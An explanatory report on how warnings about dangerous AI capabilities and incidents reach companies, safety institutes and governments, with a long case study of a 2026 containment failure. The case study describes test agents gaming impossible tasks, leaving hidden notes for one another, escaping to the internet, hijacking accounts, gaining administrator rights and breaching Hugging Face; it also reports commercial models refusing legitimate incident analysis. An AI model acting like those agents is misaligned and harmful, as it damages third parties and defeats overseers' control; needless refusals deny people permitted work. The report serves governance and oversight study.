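# Who should be alerted to emerging AI safety risks: company channels, AI safety institutes and government bodies

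## What an AI safety warning is and who can receive one

An AI safety warning is a message that an AI model can do something dangerous, or has already done something unsafe, addressed to a person or body that might act on it. The sender may be an engineer at the company that built the model, an outside tester, a customer or a victim. Depending on the country and the danger, the message may go to a manager, a government laboratory, a regulator, the police or a newspaper. These recipients differ a good deal in what they understand and what they can do.

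The most serious warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers usually identify them by the amount of computing power used to train them. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, instead defines frontier AI by what it can do, since the boundary moves as the technology improves. A company can calculate the computing power before training starts, but it has to test a model to learn its capabilities. However, a model trained with less computing power may be just as dangerous.

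The companies that build these models are usually the first to learn that one of them is dangerous. They test a model during and after training, and their own staff use it for weeks or months before any customer does, a practice known as internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. More recent models have probably spent less time in internal use. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Staff may also work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters, and so see abilities that customers would not.

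Outsiders see much less. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers and the public lack the information to judge the risks of internal deployment. The paper also records exceptions. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let British and American government testers test safeguards that were not yet public. Such access depends on the company's consent.

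Once a model is in general use, the company has less of an advantage in spotting trouble. The signs are then scattered among cloud providers, partner firms, app developers and users, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that none of them can see all the signs.

### Capability warnings and incident reports

A capability warning is a report that a model can do something dangerous, made before any harm has happened. Anthropic issued one on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An Anthropic official told Nextgov (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*,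 2026) that the company had briefed senior US officials before any outside release, and that its discussions included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models.

An incident report describes something harmful or unsafe that has already happened. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents four days later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

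Some cases between the two are disputed. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the life of an incident into four stages. Suppose a model can break into servers. That ability is a hazard. Connecting the model to the internet creates a situation in which the hazard could do damage. If the model tries to break in and a firewall stops it, that is a near miss, and if it gets through and copies customer records, that is a harm event. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, as does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. However, Sidhu and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition both rest mainly on harm that has occurred. An AI agent that escapes from its test environment but damages nothing may therefore qualify for the database without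 counting as an incident in law.

The difference matters because most legal duties to report begin only once an incident has happened. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. California lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company whose tests show that a model could help someone make a nerve agent has no incident to report under either definition, although it may have to describe the risk later in a periodic summary or when it releases the model.

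Many other places have no duty to report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious incident reporting, and 78 of them record that no rule exists. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in about a quarter of them.

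The case for requiring companies to report earlier is that it gives others more time to act. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) points out that private notice of a dangerous capability lets governments assess it and repair weak points before the information becomes public. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) would require a report before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. For instance, a developer may observe its model helping a user with a weapon but never learn what the user did next. The paper cites the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

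A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but no comparable test settles when a model's skill at hacking or biology has become dangerous. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague duty, companies afraid of liability may report everything and swamp the recipient, while companies unsure whether the law protects a given report may keep quiet. A duty triggered by deaths or damage is much easier to apply, but the warning comes late. The argument for earlier duties is therefore strongest for the few capabilities that testers can already measure with some confidence.

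### Who can receive a warning

The possible recipients fall into seven groups.

- Company bodies: the managers, safety committees and directors who can stop a test or hold back a model.
- AI safety institutes: government-backed technical bodies that test advanced models, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), usually without power to compel companies.
- Regulators and other offices that receive reports under a law, such as the European Commission's AI Office and the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).
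- Security agencies and police, who protect important systems and investigate attacks and crimes.
- Other governments, whose citizens and networks a foreign company's model may affect.
- Affected third parties, such as a firm whose software has the flaw or whose servers an AI agent has entered.
- The public, which learns through company publications, the press or open databases.

One warning can go to several recipients. Anthropic told officials about Mythos Preview, gave selected software companies access so they could fix their products, reported individual flaws to the maintainers of the affected programs, and published a general account without the details of unfixed flaws.

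*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) names four characteristics that a government recipient needs. With a little adjustment, they can be used to judge any recipient. The recipient needs enough technical understanding to tell whether a finding is real and how serious it is. It also needs the power to act, which requires legal authority, staff and money. It must be able to keep secrets, because a detailed warning about a weapon or a software flaw partly explains how to build the weapon or exploit the flaw. Finally, it should be independent of the company and have nothing to gain from the model's release. Kolt and colleagues define independence more broadly, as the motivation to respond impartially. A public body can lack that motivation even if it has no ties to industry. For example, Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking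 for reports that might make them look bad.

No recipient is strong on all four qualities: understanding, power to act, independence and confidentiality. A company's own safety staff understand the model best and its executives can switch it off at once, but they work for the firm that profits from releasing it. An AI safety institute may understand the finding nearly as well and has no product to sell, but it usually has to persuade the company to act, whereas a regulator could order it to. A journalist is independent and can put pressure on the company, but can't publish a finding and keep it confidential.

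Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that people report more freely to a body that cannot punish them. Their model case is American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate them. The recipient's inability to punish matters most for near misses and early doubts, which an employee can easily leave unreported. It matters less where the law requires the company to report, usually to a regulator.

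Kolt and colleagues expect governments to divide warnings by field, with cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies each receiving their own. Some dangers are specific to AI and fall outside these fields, such as a model that deceives its overseers or acts on its own. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that no US agency was clearly responsible for them.

### How long a warning takes

Even a good recipient can do little with a warning that arrives late, and delay can occur at three stages. Recognition delay is the time from the first recorded sign of a problem until someone with authority understands what it is. Notification delay is the time from that point until an outside body hears of the problem. Action delay is the time from notification until the recipient takes a step that changes something. The following timeline is invented.

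| Date | Event | Delay ending on this date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A test log records that a new model has written working attack code for a control system common in waterworks. | None: first recorded sign |
| 20 March | The company's head of safety reads the log, has the test repeated and concludes that the ability is real. | Recognition delay: 18 days |
| 27 March | The company informs the national AI safety institute. | Notification delay: 7 days |
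| 10 April | The institute gives water companies what they need to close the flaw. | Action delay: 14 days |

The waterworks stay exposed for 39 days after the first sign, and the company's decision to tell the government accounts for only seven of them. Yet legal deadlines mostly govern notification. California's 15-day limit, for example, starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company could leave a sign unread for weeks and still report on time. A receipt from the institute on 28 March would not end the action delay, because it would leave the waterworks just as exposed.

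Recognition delay is the hardest of the three to measure, because a log entry often looks like a warning sign only in hindsight. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff saw agents misusing an internal message board a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue even after the alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The sequence can also break down if a victim or an outside researcher notices the problem first, because the public may then hear of it before the company understands its own part in it.

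Other fields routinely time such intervals. The 7-1-7 target in public health allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the first response. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied it to 41 events in five countries and found medians of six days, zero days and eight days, although only 11 events met all three targets. The countries chose the events themselves, so the medians may not be typical. The intervals also don't match the three delays exactly. An outbreak counts as detected when anyone first records it, which is when recognition delay begins, so the one day allowed for notification has to cover both recognition and notification. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand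 from 2024 and 2025, and half of the 827 with complete dates met every target.

Software security also has a long record. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's growing ability to find software flaws, includes 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes reports of flaws to software makers and allows 120 days for a fix. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

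Few measurements have been published for AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used Microsoft's records and found that people, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services, and that the AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control. But these incidents were slow responses, failed deployments and faulty outputs, and how a team handles problems it repairs every week may be a poor guide to how a company handles its first sign of a dangerous capability. Sidhu and colleagues observe that AI also has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due only from 1 January 2027, and the law calls for anonymised, aggregated information but does not require Cal OES to state how long anything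 took.

We therefore have to rely on dated cases instead of statistics. A case can show how long a particular warning was delayed, and often who had it at the time, but not how long delays usually last. Cases become public mainly when a company chooses to describe them or a victim complains, and a warning that a safety team handled quietly in an afternoon leaves no public dates.

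## How a warning moves up inside an AI company

How an AI company handles a warning about its own model depends on which team the problem seems to belong to and who has the authority to stop a training run or hold back a release. OpenAI's process is the easiest to trace because the company has published a good deal about it since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### From an alert to a decision at OpenAI

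Often the first warning comes from software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word fragment it reads or writes) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more resource-intensive automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any written reasoning for signs such as data theft or an attempt to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting the activity. When a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

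The rule matters most in doubtful cases, such as the alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff let the test continue. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, published in late August, the alert was for a port sweep (a search for ways into other machines). Responders traced it to agents that were using a store of software packages as a message board and a bridge to the rest of the network. If the new rule covered this kind of alert, it would have required staff to pause the test, because the alarm was plainly not false.

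OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after the fact, knowing what to look for. The monitors also rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has cautioned that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

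People can raise a warning too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, lists employees, users, regulators and the press among the possible sources. Their reports go through the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then inform the relevant internal teams. A response team looks for the cause, assesses the extent of the damage, and contains the problem if necessary. The company also checks whether any law requires it to report the event. The framework sets no time limit for any of the internal steps.

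A finding that a model has become dangerously capable, but has not yet caused an incident, goes instead to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of safety leaders from several departments. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, so a warning that a model may be Critical can slow down its training.

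On paper, the advisory group has no veto, and the executives who run the business make the final decision. They have to hear from the group, but consulting external experts is optional under the Frontier Governance Framework. In Europe, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also has an oversight role. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but its technical report later that month still described the advisory group and the board committee in the same terms.

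Researchers' concerns can delay a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of security concerns its researchers had voiced. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The announcement came the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, while the whole industry was under pressure to slow down. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less pressure.

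Telling a government is a separate decision. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to reporting an incident when a law requires it, by the deadline that law sets. Otherwise, OpenAI's staff decide whether outside contact is "advisable".

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced deadlines for the company to tell the public about misalignment, which is behaviour that a model's developer did not intend. Any employee may flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve third parties, take longer. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can take the matter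 to senior leadership.

Such deadlines can do little about recognition delay, because they start only when an employee flags a case. Of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed that day, Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, eleven months before. OpenAI describes all six as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. If both are right, nobody noticed the October case until March at the earliest.

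### The escalation protocol of August 2026

OpenAI attributes its slow response before the breach partly to the fact that agents can misbehave in ways that fit neither the usual list of security incidents nor the usual list of safety incidents. A port sweep looks like a matter for security staff, while agents leaving notes for one another may look like a curiosity for alignment researchers. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the message board.

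In the technical report, OpenAI therefore planned to add a four-part misalignment escalation and response protocol to its existing incident response plan.

- Triggers based on severity. OpenAI will list the behaviours that staff must escalate and attach a response to each level of severity. Its examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting round another company's security controls.
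- Triage. Staff will assess and pass on misaligned behaviour in a set way, whether an automated monitor or an employee noticed it.
- Owners. The plan will specify which teams have to take part in the response, including security and safety staff.
- Decision rights. The protocol will settle who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, order containment, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

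The triggers are broader than those in most reporting laws. An attempt to get round a boundary counts even if it fails, so the protocol would cover near misses that neither California nor the EU would treat as incidents. Who may approve a restart also matters. OpenAI took the compromised software store offline on 5 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. A strict rule about who may restart a test could have prevented that if the person in charge had known what the agents had been doing, whereas a rule about who may stop one would not have.

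In August, OpenAI had promised much of this but not yet put it in place. It was still developing the severity levels, and the report does not identify the people who would hold the decision rights. Its list of decisions includes notifying affected parties but not notifying a government.

### Two pauses and a central halt

OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause had two causes, an incident and a capability warning. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Then on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.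 OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had no part in the breach, and OpenAI based its decision to slow the model's development only on inconclusive test results.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that its slowdown had included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI gathered more evidence about how its models behaved. The announcement does not name the person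 or body that ordered the pause.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI began it after a research model gained limited access to the internet, about a month after the company had described how it was sealing off its research systems. This time OpenAI took the more drastic step of no longer letting frontier models reach the internet at all during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and that the models found new routes to the internet.

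On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added a central halt system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A job also stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report from a Japanese news site.

The July shutdown was much slower. OpenAI stopped the active cybersecurity tests soon after it began investigating, but staff did not report that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the breach until 23 July. They ended training and use of the main model on 25 July and found one more version of a related model still running on 29 July. Some of that time was presumably spent finding where the models were running, and a quick halt helps only with jobs the company knows about. The 35 seconds also begin with the order,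 and under the August targets the alert and the decision before it could take an hour.

In November OpenAI also began requiring more evidence before work on a model goes ahead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treated full safety cases as an aspiration. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

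A safety case requires the team that wants to continue to make the argument for doing so, whereas under an alert system work continues until somebody raises a concern and convinces a person with authority. When the team gathers its evidence, it may still find a warning sign that nobody reported. But a safety case can be wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges how hard it is to make one for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

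### What the other companies promise

Most leading developers have published a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these policies share several features, including internal and external oversight and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. The wording varies by company, and the policies differ widely on notifying governments.

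In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, compared eight companies on incident reporting and government notification. The table gives its main findings.

| Company | Commitment to notify a government | Other arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify a US government body if a model needs protections above a set level | Regular reports on misuse of its models |
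| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Published research on misuse |
| OpenAI | None found | Incident plans, staff on call, ability to withdraw a model version worldwide |
| Meta | None found | Reports on its social platforms, none on frontier models |
| xAI | None found | Stated aim of being open about its risk policies |
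| Z.ai | Reports having a 24-hour contact protocol with government agencies | Reports having tested withdrawal of a model and held an emergency drill |
| DeepSeek | Chinese legal duties only | None listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | Chinese legal duties only | None listed |

Anthropic's promise has the clearest trigger. The company grades the protection its models need in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about any model that needs more than ASL-2. This duty arises from a decision Anthropic has to make anyway, and it applies even if no harm has occurred. Google DeepMind's promise has more conditions. It only "aims" to share information, and only if the model has reached one of the company's "critical capability levels", the risk is both material and unmitigated, and sharing would help make frontier AI safer. If Google DeepMind believes its safeguards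 have dealt with the risk, this wording gives it no reason to tell anyone. Neither commitment, as the Institute quotes it, sets a deadline.

The Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American and British companies in the table. Laws in California and the EU have since prompted OpenAI to publish one, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The Chinese legal duties mostly concern unlawful content, so they may not cover a model that had learned to break into computers. Z.ai's entry, the most detailed in the comparison, is based on the company's answers to a survey. It describes a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster and the ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.

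Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information with one another about exploitable flaws, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Institute could not establish how the companies use the agreement.

The Institute's comparison covers what companies report, not who at Anthropic or Google DeepMind can stop a training run or a release. Anthropic did explain why it was not pausing in August 2026. Days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were sound and pointed to a 186-page risk report, as The Next Web reported. It considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as those safeguards held. Outsiders can examine the reasoning Anthropic published, but Anthropic itself judged that the safeguards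 were holding.

### The case for company channels, and the objection

The strongest argument for telling the company first is that it can stop the model. While OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could change its passwords and clean its machines, but it could not switch the agents off. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They could do this because they had the logs, the access and some idea of what the test was supposed to look like, whereas an official with full legal powers would still have had to ask them for help.

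The objection is that the people who decide have a commercial interest in carrying on. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and reports that stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock market listings in the summer of 2026. At OpenAI, the leadership that can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation is also accountable for the delays. An employee who is overruled about publishing an incident can appeal only to that same leadership.

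OpenAI's conduct since July is evidence against the crudest form of this objection. The company paused training twice and delayed a release, each time at a cost. But the August pause followed a breach that Hugging Face had already made public. The September pause is better evidence because it was a response to limited internet access, which is much less serious than a break-in, although OpenAI was under close scrutiny by then. Neither pause shows how a company would treat a worrying test result in the week before an important release if nobody outside knew about it.

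Commercial interest does not explain every failure either. OpenAI's account contains no sign that the staff on call on 27 June were thinking about revenue. They had the main facts but misjudged what they meant. A rule requiring OpenAI to tell a government first would have made no difference that day, because nobody at the company believed there was anything to tell. Better triggers and a presumption in favour of pausing address that kind of mistake, and only the company can apply them in the first hour.

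The conflict of interest matters more in the days that follow, when leadership decides whether to restart a test, release a model or tell anyone outside. Independent reviewers could help with those decisions, but OpenAI chose its own reviewers after the breach. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and arranged for the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Uninvited outsiders mostly have to wait until a model is released. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. By then, the model had been available to customers for several days.

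## The 2026 containment failures: who learned what, and when

A containment failure occurs when an AI agent under test reaches systems outside its test environment. The best documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has published times to the minute for much of it, Hugging Face has published its own account, and outside researchers have studied more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. We can therefore often tell who knew what on which day, but nearly everything known about decisions inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

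The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in an environment designed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not pass honestly looked for another way to pass, first in OpenAI's own systems and then outside them.

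| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's report shows |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' message board | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
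| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident | Incident responders, but their leaders miss the significance of the board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI, which believes it has fixed the problem |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects an intruder and cuts it off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public and law enforcement, but not who was responsible |
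| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin stopping test runs at 17:37 | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same events | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes the link | Everyone |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | OpenAI |

### The signs in May and June

The earliest trace dates from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to the software store that OpenAI had provided for downloading packages. Nobody could have been expected to find that significant. On 12 May, an agent in a training run was missing a file it needed for its task and left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

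Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI's report does not identify the team or record whom it told. This is the first time anyone at OpenAI is known to have learned both that agents were communicating and that they could reach the internet, the two facts that mattered most in July.

Agents were already active on Hugging Face's site by then. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from 16 September, cites researchers who reviewed the activity and found that the agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI had described some of this in its August report, including agents' use of login tokens that other people had exposed online. It attributed the 26 May activity to an unrelated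 research workload and found no evidence connecting it to the July breach. Even if OpenAI is right about that, its agents were misusing other people's Hugging Face accounts eight weeks before the two companies exchanged information.

The delay also affected the next model. On 11 June OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model that had access to the software store and to the messages earlier models had left there, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. This model drove the July break-in. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind it and found that agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. We cannot know whether the model would have behaved better if someone had closed the message board in May. But the May observation was relevant to the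 model OpenAI was about to train, as well as to the misused software, and there is no sign that anyone recognized this.

The alert of 27 June gave the company a second chance. The responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised how the agents were misusing the software store. They may not have known that agents had obtained administrator rights over the store the evening before. In OpenAI's report, evidence of that takeover appears only in the account of 5 July. If the responders did not have that evidence, they misjudged strange behaviour when they advised letting the run continue, but they did not knowingly ignore a takeover.

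### The outage and the restart

The agents kept working in the store for another week, until the volume of their activity made it unavailable late on 4 July. Other people needed the service, so the outage brought in the incident responders, who opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. They found the administrator-level compromise, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

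OpenAI also reported the software flaw to JFrog, which develops the store's software, on 6 July, within about a day of finding the compromise. Its report records no outside warning at that stage about the agents that had discovered and used the flaw. Software companies have a long-established routine for reporting vulnerabilities, so a security engineer knows whom to tell and roughly what to send. Nobody at OpenAI had a comparable routine for reporting that several agents were cooperating against instructions.

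*OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had solved the problem and went back to work. Axios also reports that the company cleared the message board during the repair, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board. Both can be true if staff wiped the messages along with everything else the agents had left in the store. On-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information either had not reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests or had reached them in a form that did not seem important.

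The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. Later that day they set up a new message board.

### How Hugging Face found the intruder

The agents suspected that Hugging Face hosted material about the tests they were taking. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' login credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July the agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems, and that afternoon they ran their first commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

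Hugging Face missed signs too. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised the priority of the alerts as they should have, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report of 27 July. Even so, Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access by 14:14 UTC on 13 July, the time of their last recorded action. That was less than 58 hours after confidential data first leaked.

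Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection of the intrusion to a system that uses AI to sort real threats from routine noise. The company then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines. The disclosure correctly described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face did not yet know which model powered it.

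By then Hugging Face had also gone to the authorities. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI did not notice its agents' hacking until after the FBI had been notified. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, drawing on the same Reuters reporting, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face's disclosure supports this order of events, since it mentions a report to law enforcement and appeared four days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them, and the FBI declined to comment. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation.

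The police therefore had a report of a break-in by an unknown AI system, while OpenAI had the responsible agents' logs but did not know a break-in had occurred. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

### From the second alert to the shutdown

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected with the software store. Agents in later test runs were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI describes these attacks as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its report mentions no alarm triggered by the break-in itself. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the link to Hugging Face.

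Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. That is fairly quick for a weekend incident involving an unfamiliar kind of intruder, but before then the agents read 956 stored secrets (including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool), took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, eight hours after the agents created it.

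On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's software store. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face learned only that week that OpenAI was responsible.

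Reuters' sources, as retold by CTech, give a slightly different account, in which OpenAI staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, after Hugging Face had published its post. Reuters could not establish what had prompted them to look. If the post did, Hugging Face alerted OpenAI by going public. If it was the alert, OpenAI's own monitoring eventually worked, though the alert was about a different incident. OpenAI's version is probably the better guide to the sequence, because it gives precise times and explains how the credentials connected the two investigations, but it does not rule out that the post had made staff more attentive.

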